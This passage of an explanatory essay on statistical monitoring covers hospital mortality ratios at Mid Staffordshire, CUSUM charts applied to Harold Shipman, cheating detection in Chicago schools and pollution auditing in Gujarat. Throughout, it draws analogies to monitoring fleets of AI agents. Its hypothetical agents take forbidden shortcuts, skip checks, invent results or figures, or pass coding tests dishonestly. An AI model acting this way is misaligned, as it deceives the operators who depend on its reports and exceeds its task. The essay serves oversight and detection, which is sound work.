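Chance also affects the ratio. A rough 95% range is the ratio multiplied by (1 ± 1.96 ÷ √(observed deaths)). In one calculation for the financial year 2005/06, Mid Staffordshire had 878 deaths against 698.6 expected. This gives a ratio of 126 and a range of about 117 to 134, so chance did not explain the excess.

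But the range doesn't account for errors in the number of expected deaths, which were a bigger problem. For the same year, Jarman gave the first inquiry a ratio of 124 and the second a ratio of 117. The number of deaths hardly changed between the three calculations, but the expected number rose from 699 to 749 as the model and data changed. The ratio was therefore much less certain than its statistical range implied, though it was high in every version.

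### Why the trust blamed coding

The trust had been able to see its own figures since February 2006, when it bought Dr Foster's monitoring software. Staff opened the software 52 times that March, during their training, but they averaged only about eight times a month over the two years to March 2008.

In early 2007, the software showed a ratio of 114 for the trust. The guide published in April put it at 127, the fourth-highest in England. Dr Foster had recalculated the national baseline and changed its method, in a way that could penalise hospitals with weak coding. The company apologised for not giving better warning and suggested that incomplete coding of patients' other illnesses might explain the jump.

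Coding was indeed poor. The trust re-read the notes for nine of the 14 deaths it had coded under syncope, or fainting, and changed the code for six. It also re-read the notes for six of the 11 deaths coded under abdominal pain and changed all six codes. But the reviewers used the notes only to check the codes, not to assess whether the patients had received good care. As an analyst at the Healthcare Commission later wrote, "these patients are dying of something", so correcting the codes might also just move an excess of deaths to another category.

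The trust's board was also reassured by the crude death rate, the share of admitted patients who die. A June 2007 report to the board put this at 1.3% for the latest year, below a national range of 1.5% to 3.0%, and stated that there were no obvious major problems. Jarman thought the correct figure was 1.9%. More importantly, most deaths occur among emergency patients, and the trust's crude death rate for them was 30% above the national average that year. The overall rate was lower because it included patients admitted for planned treatment, who rarely died.

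The commission's own analysis separated planned from emergency admissions. Mortality among planned admissions was not high, but the mortality ratio for adult emergency patients was between 127 and 145 over the three years to March 2008. Yet that month the trust was still blaming its system for recording and coding data, according to Digital Health's *Data recording may explain trusts high death rate* (2008).

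### How reassurance passed between organisations

The West Midlands Strategic Health Authority supervised the region's hospital trusts, including six of the ten with the highest published mortality ratios in England. It first checked death rates across the region's whole population and found them normal. The Public Inquiry points out that such a large total can hide excess deaths at one hospital.

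The authority met the trust's managers in May 2007 and was reassured because they came well prepared. In June, it rated the trust "red" for quality and safety in an internal document, citing the trust's mortality ratio and infections. But it did not mention the ratio when it supported the trust's application for foundation status. According to Monitor's minutes from October, the authority's representative said there were no concerns about quality, though he later doubted that he would have put it that way. The trust did not tell Monitor about its mortality alerts either.

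The local primary care trust, which bought hospital care for people in the area, had no statistical experts of its own. Its board paper repeated what the hospitals had told the regional authority, including that they had looked for dangerous clinical practice and found none.

In July, the trust's chief executive told the authority that Dr Foster had confirmed the trust's mortality was at the low end nationally. Dr Foster had supplied only the crude death rate. Its director, Roger Taylor, said the company had meant to show that this rate gave no reassurance, but accepted that it had not said so explicitly.

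Meanwhile, the Healthcare Commission was receiving separate alerts about deaths from particular conditions. It planned to tell the regional authority about them at a meeting in November 2007, but the meeting was cancelled and the authority did not find out until late January. One of the authority's directors told Francis that the high ratio had not unduly worried him because councillors and MPs were not raising concerns. The councillors responsible for scrutinising the hospital had no expert advice and did not think finding problems was their job.

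Much of the apparently independent agreement among several bodies rested on the trust's own account, or on the assumption that somebody else would have noticed any problems. Several dashboards built from the same agents' logs would have the same weakness.

### The dispute over mortality ratios

Jarman defends the ratio as a guide to where managers should investigate, not as a measure of avoidable deaths. It is based on deaths, which are hard to misrecord. At Mid Staffordshire, 13 of the 56 diagnosis groups had significantly high ratios in 2005/06 and none had a significantly low one. Dr Foster's analysts calculated the trust's overall ratio in three ways and got 127, 116 and 120. Jarman also found that, across England, hospitals with the highest ratios tended to have more dissatisfied patients.

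The commission received 11 alerts about the trust, four of them after its investigation began. It decided to investigate because local people complained and the trust could not support its claim that bad data caused the alerts. The ratio and the alerts therefore helped start the investigation that exposed the neglect, even if coding inflated them.

Critics think the ratio depends too heavily on things other than care. The regional authority commissioned Richard Lilford and Mohammed Mohammed of the University of Birmingham to study it. In June 2008, three months after the investigation began, they reported little evidence of a systematic link between the ratio and quality of care. Hospitals appeared to get worse ratios if their coding was incomplete, or if few dying people in their area could get care outside hospital. Lilford and Mohammed also argued that the model wrongly assumes each risk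 factor has the same effect everywhere. For example, a diabetes code means something different at a hospital that records only severe cases than at one that records every case. Lilford and Peter Pronovost, an American patient safety researcher, have argued that the ratio is too noisy for judging hospitals.

The study's own examination of care was too limited to clear Mid Staffordshire. The researchers did not have the nurses they needed to complete it, and the two conditions they tested there were not among those with the trust's highest ratios. At George Eliot Hospital, which had the highest ratio in the region, reviewers read the notes of 231 patients who had died despite being at low risk. They found problems in care that might have contributed to 69 deaths and had caused seven more. Arguing over the ratio's method could not have revealed these serious failings.

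Low ratios are also open to doubt. Mid Staffordshire's ratio fell from 113 in 2007/08 to 92 the next year, as deaths fell from 946 to 818 and expected deaths rose from 836 to 888. If expected deaths had stayed at 836, the ratio would still have fallen to 98, so most of the improvement came from the drop in counted deaths. But coding can change that count too, because giving a death a new main diagnosis can move it out of the 56 groups.

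Jarman suspected manipulation. The trust had sharply increased its use of the palliative care code, which raises expected deaths. It had also recorded a broken hip as the main diagnosis much less often, and the ratio for that group had fallen from 259 to 93. The trust's coding manager denied trying to lower the ratio and said she wanted accurate records. At another trust with a similar rise in palliative care coding, coders had misread an instruction. Francis found no proof of dishonesty but thought gaming was possible. He concluded that a high ratio should always prompt an examination of care, and that a low one offers little reassurance without an independent audit of the data.

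Some people also read too much into the high ratio. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013), published on the day of Francis's second report, said that failings at the trust had "resulted in up to 1200 deaths" between 2005 and 2009. The ratio can't support that claim. In the table that Jarman gave the first inquiry, deaths exceeded the expected number by 492 over the three years to March 2008. That figure is the number of deaths counted minus the number a model predicted, and it doesn't show how many patients would have lived with better care.

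### What reviewers found in 3,400 records

After the second inquiry, a government-commissioned review recommended comparing mortality ratios with avoidable deaths identified by doctors. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) did this for 34 English trusts with a wide range of ratios. At each trust, staff randomly selected the records of 100 patients who had died in either 2009 or 2012/13. Sixty-seven experienced doctors then looked for problems in care that had contributed to each death, and judged how likely the patient would have been to survive that admission without them.

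The doctors judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths, or 3.6%, more likely than not to have been avoidable. This share was only slightly higher in trusts with higher ratios, rising by 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7) between a ratio of 105 and one of 115. The data are therefore consistent with no link, and a strong link is unlikely.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths in a year, 36 of them avoidable, and a mortality ratio of 100. If worse care doubles the avoidable deaths, total deaths rise to 1,036 and the ratio to 103.6. Chance alone can easily move the ratio by six points in either direction. As in the fleet of 10,000 agents, there are so many ordinary cases that they hide the ones that matter. Poor care could explain all of Mid Staffordshire's excess deaths in 2005/06 only if about a fifth of the hospital's deaths were avoidable.

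The record review also has weaknesses. When a second doctor judged 486 of the cases, agreement was only moderate, at 0.45 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Reliable judgements would have required at least five reviewers per record. Reviewers could also have looked up a trust's ratio, but Hogan and colleagues note that this would probably have made the link look stronger than it was.

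These results weaken the case for ranking hospitals by their mortality ratios, but they don't show that Stafford's ratio was a false alarm, because an average relationship across 34 trusts is weak evidence about one extreme hospital. Deaths are also a poor measure of neglect. Many of the patients left thirsty, in pain or in dirty sheets did not die, so a hospital could treat people this way and still have a ratio of 100.

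Counting avoidable deaths directly would not produce a fair ranking either. The government planned to rank hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, considered this statistically unsuitable, partly because it is hard to judge whether any one death was avoidable. The samples would also be too small. Divided equally among England's 141 acute trusts, 2,000 deaths would be about 14 per trust. If 3.6% of those deaths were avoidable, the average trust's sample would contain about half an avoidable death.

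The Phoenix inspectors learned a lot from 226 appointments because most of the patients in their sample had waited too long. At Stafford, the Healthcare Commission learned a lot from the notes of just 30 patients who had died. It found at least one unsatisfactory element of treatment or monitoring in many of these cases. This small sample was informative because the reviewers were looking for poor care, which is much more common than deaths that better care would have prevented.

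### Looking for problems or for reassurance

Mary Dixon-Woods, a professor at the University of Leicester, led a large study of the NHS after the first revelations about Stafford. *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways organisations use information.

Organisations that engage in "problem-sensing" look for their own weaknesses. They use the required measures but also listen to patients and staff, visit wards unannounced, shadow employees or send in people posing as patients. Organisations that engage in "comfort-seeking" want reassurance and a good external image. They rely on a narrow range of data, focus on showing that they meet outside demands, and may dismiss critical staff as "whining".

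The evidence for this distinction is broad but mostly qualitative. The researchers conducted just over 300 interviews with senior figures, managers and frontline staff, spent more than 650 hours observing care, and collected 793 sets of minutes from 71 trust boards. They then developed the two categories through discussion and published few of the underlying observations in their overview. They did not report sorting the trusts into the two categories and comparing patient outcomes, so the study cannot show how much harm comfort-seeking causes.

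Their survey data offer some indirect support. Trusts whose staff were more engaged and felt better supported by their managers had lower mortality ratios. That ratio is disputed, but trusts with more satisfied and committed staff also had more satisfied patients, and patient satisfaction does not depend on diagnosis codes. It is unclear which caused which, since working in a good hospital probably makes staff happier.

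The ratio at Stafford was ambiguous, and the trust and the regional authority were right to ask whether it was accurate, but they could have sent somebody to the wards at the same time. Cynthia Bower, then the authority's chief executive, told the Public Inquiry that if the Birmingham study had included watching care and interviewing patients, "we might have seen what the HCC [Healthcare Commission] saw". She also said that it would have been highly unusual for such an authority to send its staff onto wards.

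Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that frontline staff very often knew about problems but felt powerless to fix them. Some thought data was collected mainly so that managers could blame individuals when something went wrong. Staff who believe this have good reason to keep problems out of the records.

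## Harold Shipman and the monitoring of individual doctors

A mortality ratio for a whole hospital combines the work of hundreds of people. If one of them is causing deaths, counting deaths separately for each person's work should make that person easier to find. The most extreme test of this idea is Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) in Hyde, near Manchester. He murdered patients with injections of diamorphine, a strong painkiller related to heroin. The Shipman Inquiry, led by the judge Janet Smith, at first identified 215 victims over 24 years. Its final report raised this to 218 and estimated the true total at about 250, according to The National Archives.

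No routine statistic showed the murders, because nobody counted deaths by doctor. As the UK Government's *Learning from tragedy, keeping patients safe* (2007) explains, the main check on each death was a certificate that the patient's own doctor filled in. Registrars made sure the certificate was complete, but they had no medical training and could not see the patient's records. A cremation also needed a form signed by a second doctor, and GPs from a neighbouring practice often signed these forms for Shipman.

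### A neighbour compares two numbers

One of those GPs, Linda Reynolds, went to the coroner in March 1998. According to the Shipman Inquiry's *The Police Investigation of March 1998* (2003), she reported that her practice knew of 16 cremations among Shipman's patients in three months. Over the same period, 14 of her practice's own patients had died, though it had about three times as many as he did.

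If the two practices had the same underlying death rate, each of these 30 deaths would have had a one in four chance of being among Shipman's patients. He would have had 16 or more of them about once in 1,200 such comparisons. That is strong evidence when only one doctor is being examined. But England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs, so around 20 innocent ones would look equally bad by chance in any three months.

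Reynolds also knew the circumstances of the deaths, which a count leaves out. The dead were mostly elderly women who had not seemed ill and were found at home, alone and fully dressed, often by Shipman himself.

The detective who investigated did not understand why the death rates mattered. The register office gave him only 19 or 20 of the 31 certificates Shipman had signed in six months. Alan Banks, a doctor at the health authority, then read 14 patients' records. Thirteen of the patients were women, 12 had died at home, and Shipman had been there around the time of death in ten cases. But Banks knew and respected Shipman, and nobody had told him about the death rates. Whenever something struck him as odd, he found an innocent explanation. His review reassured the detective, who closed the case in April.

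When the investigation began, the bodies of two victims were still available for a post-mortem, which would have found morphine. No post-mortem was done, and Shipman killed three more patients. The police took serious action only after he forged the will of the last one, Kathleen Grundy.

### How a cumulative sum chart works

After Shipman's conviction, statisticians tested whether a method from manufacturing could have exposed him sooner. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, grew out of quality control on production lines. It adds up small excesses over time, so it can detect a persistent rise that no single year's figure would prove. For a doctor, it works like this:

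1. Calculate the expected number of deaths in each period, μ, from local death rates and the ages of the doctor's patients.
2. Choose the increase worth detecting, R. If R = 2, the chart looks for a doubling.
3. At the end of each period, count the deaths, x, and calculate the score W = x ln R − (R − 1)μ.
4. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold, h.

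If deaths occur independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of x deaths is e^(−μ)μ^x/x!. Replacing μ with Rμ multiplies this probability by R^x e^(−(R − 1)μ). The score W is the natural logarithm of that factor, so it is positive when the count fits the higher rate better than the expected one.

The table follows an invented doctor with ten expected deaths a year, R = 2 and h = 6.9.

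| Year | Deaths | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −4.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −1.68 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 21 | +4.56 | 5.65 |
| 5 | 19 | +3.17 | 8.82 (alarm) |

No single year's score reaches the threshold, but the combined score for three bad years does. Without the floor at zero, the total would have fallen to −6.13 after the first two years and reached only 2.69 by year 5.

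The threshold of 6.9 is roughly the natural logarithm of 1,000. When the total reaches it, the deaths since the total was last at zero are about 1,000 times as likely at double the expected rate as at the expected rate. This doesn't mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the doctor's rate has doubled, because real doublings are rare and the starting date is in effect the one that looks worst for the doctor.

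### When a chart would have flagged Shipman

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, analysed deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. They used a test that adds up the same kind of score as the CUSUM but lets the total go below zero. The test raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

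People usually cite the earlier date. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, has since repeated it to a public inquiry. His *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2024) puts the alarm after only about 40 deaths, with a very low error rate. Shipman may have murdered more than 40 people by then. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a woman he killed in January 1986 was his 65th confirmed or probable victim.

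The 1985 alarm also depended on data that nobody had at the time. Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed Shipman's practice in 2001, counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his surgery, and compared them with those of other local GPs. By 1998, Shipman had signed 224 more than expected for people aged 65 or over, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry later confirmed. So an aggregate figure can be very informative if it covers the right unit and the right events. But Baker already knew that Shipman killed mostly elderly people at home, and an analyst in 1985 would not have known to single out those deaths.

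The inquiry commissioned a more realistic test from Imperial College London. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) charted annual deaths from 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 GPs in five English health authorities, using deaths from the statutory register linked to GPs' patient lists (Digital Health, *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work*, 2003). Death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs even after adjusting for age, so the researchers also allowed for differences between patients that their data did not show.

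Their charts did flag Shipman, but much later. Edile Murdoch, a consultant who treats newborn babies, told the Thirlwall Inquiry that the alarm would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. That would have been around the autumn of 1996, when Shipman had already killed most of his victims.

### The other doctors on the list

With a threshold designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations, 33 of the 1,009 GPs triggered an alarm. Raising the setting to four standard deviations reduced this to 12. Shipman was on both lists, but Spiegelhalter told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) that the other 11 doctors on the shorter list had all triggered the alarm before him. Across 27,000 GPs, the same rates would produce about 880 alarms over seven years at the lower setting, or 320 at the higher one.

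The Shipman Inquiry asked local health organisations to investigate those 11 doctors. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) describes the investigation of the five who worked in West Sussex. Adjusted for age and sex, their patients' death rates were between 1.45 and 2.39 times the county's. About 37% of the deaths occurred in nursing homes and hospitals outside the NHS, compared with 22% across the county. The doctors with the most nursing-home deaths also had the highest death rates (correlation 0.95), though a correlation based on five doctors is fragile.

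Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients and found no evidence of poor care. In 39 cases, however, neither was sure about signing the death certificate from the notes. Only one of those 39 files had adequate information about the patient's last illness or most recent care. Billett and colleagues blame poor record-keeping, which is probably right, but Banks had suggested a similar explanation for the gaps in Shipman's records. The two reviewers also knew which doctors they were checking and why. No one knew how many deaths to expect in those nursing homes, where care might itself have been poor.

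The alarms about these five doctors were statistically correct, because their patients did die at unusually high rates. A higher threshold reduces alarms caused by chance, but it doesn't distinguish a murderer from a doctor who looks after a nursing home. That requires an investigation, which Billett and colleagues found slow and expensive.

### From one agent to 10,000

A CUSUM can monitor an AI agent's failures in the same way. Suppose an agent normally averages 0.5 failures a day but now averages 1.5, and the operator sets R = 3. Each day's score is 1.10x − 1, where x is the number of failures that day. At the normal rate, the average score is −0.45, so the total keeps returning to zero. At the new rate, the average score is about 0.65, so the total passes 6.9 in about 11 days.

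False alarms are a bigger problem when an operator watches many agents. A common rule flags any measurement more than three standard deviations above its average. If the measurement is normally distributed, chance produces such a result 0.135% of the time, so applying the rule daily to 10,000 well-behaved agents gives about 13 false alarms a day.

Even that is optimistic for rare failures, which do not follow a normal distribution. If each agent does 50 tasks and averages 0.5 failures, the rule flags every agent with three or more failures, including about 140 normal agents a day. The agent whose average has risen to 1.5 failures would be flagged only about one day in five.

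The CUSUM does much better because it accumulates evidence from earlier days. If failures are independent and occur at a steady normal rate, an agent's false alarms are on average at least e^h days apart. With h = 6.9, that is about 1,000 days, so 10,000 agents produce at most about ten false alarms a day. Doubling h to 13.8 reduces this to at most about one every 100 days, while the delay in detecting the changed agent rises only from 11 days to about 21. A large fleet is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, if the operator can tolerate about ten more days of extra failures.

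After 2007, the Healthcare Commission, a health regulator, ran a system that Spiegelhalter had helped to design. It screened at least 10,000 death indicators, about 150 for each hospital trust. He told the Thirlwall Inquiry that the system had to flag only extreme results, because flagging merely high ones would have overwhelmed the staff. It flagged Mid Staffordshire almost as soon as the commission switched it on. The system stopped at the start of the Covid pandemic, and as far as he knew in January 2025, nobody had restarted it.

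Spiegelhalter's evidence also covered deaths at the Countess of Chester Hospital's neonatal unit, where the nurse Lucy Letby worked until 2016. A jury later convicted her of murdering seven babies. Newswav's *Rise in baby deaths at hospital ‘not an outlier’, Letby inquiry hears* reports his view that the rise was surprising for that hospital but not for the country. With about 150 neonatal units, he would expect a rise that large at one of them every year by chance. The statistics alone could not show whether anyone had caused the deaths.

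England's new maternity monitoring system accepts frequent false alarms and keeps the first response small. According to NHS England's *Annex 4*, it uses a CUSUM to look for a doubling of stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies born at term. A hospital site with a normal rate would pass the lower threshold once every 20 periods on average and the upper one once every 100. NHS England describes these as 95% and 99% confidence that a signal is not due to chance, but this claim is too strong. Among 100 normal sites, about five would pass the lower threshold in each period, and if only one other site had deteriorated, most of the signals would be false. But a signal only prompts a rapid safety check, which is far less drastic than investigating a doctor for murder.

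### Expected rates and independent records

All these calculations depend on the expected rate, which varies with the work. An agent that handles disputed invoices will fail more often than one that handles routine ones, just as a doctor with nursing-home patients will see more deaths. An operator could instead compare each agent with its own past, but then an agent that has always misbehaved would look normal, and a baseline taken from Shipman's own practice would have included his murders.

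The chart also needs records that the suspect does not write. Shipman could not keep a death out of the public register, even when he invented its cause. If the chart had counted only the deaths that doctors referred to the coroner as suspicious, his total might have stayed at zero. England and Wales have since introduced medical examiners, who check causes of death independently. ITV News' *Letby attacks could have been spotted earlier if ‘dots joined up’* (2025) reports that the Shipman Inquiry first suggested this.

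For an agent, the equivalent of the death register might be a server's record of refused logins, or a list of cases that customers reopened after the agent had marked them as solved. These records are also imperfect, since a customer may never notice a figure the agent invented.

### What counts as one unit

A CUSUM works only if each unit keeps its identity long enough to build up a history. This is difficult even for doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best warned that plans in 2004 to register patients with a practice instead of an individual GP would complicate monitoring.

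Suppose each of six GPs expects ten deaths a year and one of them starts to have 20. With R = 2, that doctor's total rises by 3.9 a year and passes the alarm threshold of 6.9 in about two years. The practice as a whole has 70 deaths instead of 60, so its average score is 70 × 0.693 − 60, or about −11, and its total stays near zero. Even with R set to 7/6 to match the practice's actual increase, an alarm would take almost nine years. Shipman also left a group practice to work alone in 1992, so a chart for either practice would have covered only part of his career.

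AI agents can be much more short-lived than doctors. If an operator starts a new copy for each task and deletes it afterwards, no copy has a history to chart. The operator has to group the tasks by something that lasts longer, and the best choice depends on the suspected cause:

- **Model version:** a new version may take forbidden shortcuts more often than the old one.
- **Prompt:** one set of standing instructions may reward speed so strongly that agents skip checks.
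- **Task type:** some tasks may be impossible to complete honestly, which tempts agents to invent results.
- **Customer:** one customer may be steering agents towards misuse.

Each task can count towards all four groupings. An operator with four model versions, 50 prompts, 20 task types and 200 customers would need 274 charts to monitor each grouping separately. Charting every combination would take 800,000 charts, and a fleet that does 500,000 tasks a day would average less than one task per chart per day. A more practical approach would be to chart the groupings separately, then add the few combinations that somebody has reason to suspect.

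Grouping tasks by type can also reveal misbehaviour that sorting by agent misses, such as the 50 bad tasks spread across 50 agents in the earlier fleet example. Suppose those tasks are all of the same type and the scoring counts them as failures. If the fleet does 25,000 tasks of that type a day and 1% normally fail, daily failures rise from about 250 to 300. A CUSUM with R = 1.2 would typically pass 6.9 on the second day. If the operator had instead grouped the tasks by customer, and the 50 failures were spread evenly across 200 customers, each customer's chart would gain only one extra failure every four days.

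When a new version of a model replaces an old one, its chart starts with no history, and the old version's failure rate may be a poor guide to what is normal for the new one. A second chart, organised by task type and continued across the change, preserves the history, but a jump in it could mean either that the new version misbehaves more or that it is worse at the work.

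## Retests and random audits in Chicago, Gujarat and Indonesia

A control chart can show that a doctor's or an AI agent's results are unusual, but someone still has to find out why. Reading patients' notes is slow. Schools can check more quickly by retesting the same children under supervision. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions again, and engineers can dig into a road to see what it contains.

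Economists have studied all three kinds of check, using comparison groups to show what would have happened anyway. The studies in India and Indonesia also tested whether people behave better when they expect a check.

### Signs of cheating in Chicago's test scores

Around 2000, about 100,000 children in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and maths, each spring. The scores began to matter much more in 1996, when the district started putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. The district could close a school that failed to improve and dismiss or reassign all its staff. Soon afterwards, children in some grades had to reach a minimum score to move up a year.

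School staff also had opportunities to cheat. The test papers arrived a week or two early. After the test, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched pupils' answers to every question between 1993 and 2000 for evidence of cheating by school staff. They combined two signs, neither of which proves much alone.

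One sign is a class whose scores jump and then fall back. Real learning partly lasts into the next year, while a changed answer sheet teaches a child nothing. For each class, they ranked the average gain against all other classes in the same subject, grade and year, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). They then followed the same children into the next year and calculated

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

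A class that ranks in the middle both years scores 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.98 one year and 0.05 the next scores about 1.86, close to the maximum of 2.

The other sign is a strange pattern of answers within the class. They used four measures of this:

- Many pupils give the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, when their past scores and backgrounds make this very unlikely.
- Pupils agree with each other unusually often across the whole test.
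- Pupils agree far more on a few questions than on the rest.
- Pupils miss easy questions but get hard ones right.

Classes without cheating can show either sign. A good teacher can produce a big jump in scores, and pupils who have spent months on fractions may all answer the fraction questions in the same way. In most of the data, the two signs were largely unrelated. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with extreme swings in their scores rose steeply. The researchers used ordinary classes to estimate how often both signs would occur together by chance, and counted the excess as cheating.

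For each of the four tests (one in reading and three in maths), they estimated that 1.1% to 2.1% of classes cheated, depending on where they set the cut-offs. They put the share that cheated on at least one test in a given year at 3.4% to 5.6%, with a headline estimate of 4% to 5%.

This is probably too low, because when Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to imitate a cheating teacher, their method missed many of the altered classes. It caught only 4% of cases in which they had corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, and fewer than 60% when they had corrected six answers for half the class. It produced few false positives, though. It flagged a simulated good teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class only 2% of the time, and it found no cheating when Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils into imaginary classes.

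The new rules increased cheating in low-scoring classes, where the pressure was greatest. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the cheating rate on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points, and the end of automatic promotion by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. The rules had no significant effect in classes well above average. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' tests were about 50% more likely to cheat. Teachers with two grades in one room were much less likely to cheat, as they would have had to falsify two different tests.

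Nobody could have detected this cheating from the citywide scores. The Chicago Reporter covered an earlier, lower estimate of about 700 cases between 1993 and 1999, or some 2% of classrooms. According to the researchers, this cheating explained no more than 10% of the rise in scores and had no appreciable effect on the citywide results, so the city's average was still roughly right.

### The supervised retest

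Arne Duncan, who ran the district, read this work and invited the two economists to help choose classes for retesting in spring 2002. The district already retested about 100 classes a year, selected at first at random and later for having the largest gains. But it almost never punished anyone for cheating, and Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to disciplinary action on this test (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002).

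The budget covered retests in at most 120 of the district's nearly 7,000 classrooms, and specially trained staff retested 117. They gave each class a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely. The researchers selected classes using only their answer patterns and score gains from that year, because the next year's scores did not exist yet.

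The table shows how much the average score rose from spring 2001 to spring 2002, and how it then changed on the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a school year.

| Group | Classes | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain over the year | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
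| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random from the rest | 24 | 14.5* | −2.3* | 14.5* | −2.3* |

*Reading and maths combined, because each of these classes took only one of the tests.

Classes with both signs of cheating lost more than a year's progress in reading within a few weeks, while the 17 classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept almost all of their gains. More than 80% of the most suspicious classes lost more than seven points in reading, and none of the 17 did. Some of the fall could be innocent. The children may not have tried as hard, because staff told them the retest would not affect them, and unusually high scores tend to drop on a second test anyway. But both explanations also apply to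 the 17 classes that kept most of their gains.

The maths results were less clear. Even after the retest, the most suspicious classes had gained 19.3 points over the year, compared with a city average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt think they selected some honest classes whose pupils had learned a lot, because they chose classes partly for their large gains.

The retest also showed which answer patterns best predicted a fall in scores. Classes in the top 1% for missing easy questions while getting hard ones right lost about ten points more than other classes with similar results on the other three measures. Classes in the top 1% for identical blocks of answers, the most visually striking pattern, lost only about three points more, and that difference was barely statistically significant.

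In 29 classes, scores had fallen by more than a year's progress on average. District staff examined the erasures on those classes' answer sheets and visited the schools. The district then began disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff.

Retesting 117 classes chosen at random would have been a poor way to find cheats. If 4% to 5% of classes cheated, the sample would have contained only five or six of them. But the district needed the comparison groups to interpret the falls in scores. Without them, a cheating teacher could have blamed the lower scores on bored pupils. The tips also had some value, since the statistical method would not have selected any of those four classes.

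Operators of AI agents can run a similar retest. If a coding agent passes unusually many tests, the operator can give it similar tasks with locked test files and some extra hidden tests. The operator should also retest agents that nobody suspects, for comparison, because the locked version may be harder for honest agents too.

### Auditors who work for the factory

A retest can be trusted only if the people who run it are independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Under rules that the state's High Court set in 1996, each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

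Auditors needed new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

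Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The 240 plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
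- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

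These repeat measurements, or back-checks, are random audits of the auditors. A random audit is a close, independent check of cases chosen by chance. Auditors in the experiment knew that one reading in five would get a back-check, but they couldn't tell beforehand which ones.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some of the control plants to compare reported and measured pollution under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, but in the back-checks 59% did. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

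The reports also clustered just below the limit, as the English ambulance times did at eight minutes. Auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the particulate limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Because the back-checks found no similar cluster in actual emissions, the pattern in the reports did not come from factories cutting their pollution to just under the limit.

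Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading when someone other than the plant had assigned and paid it. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting remained, as auditors in the new system put 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

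About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

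Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. A dashboard that showed only the compliance rate would have missed most of the improvement.

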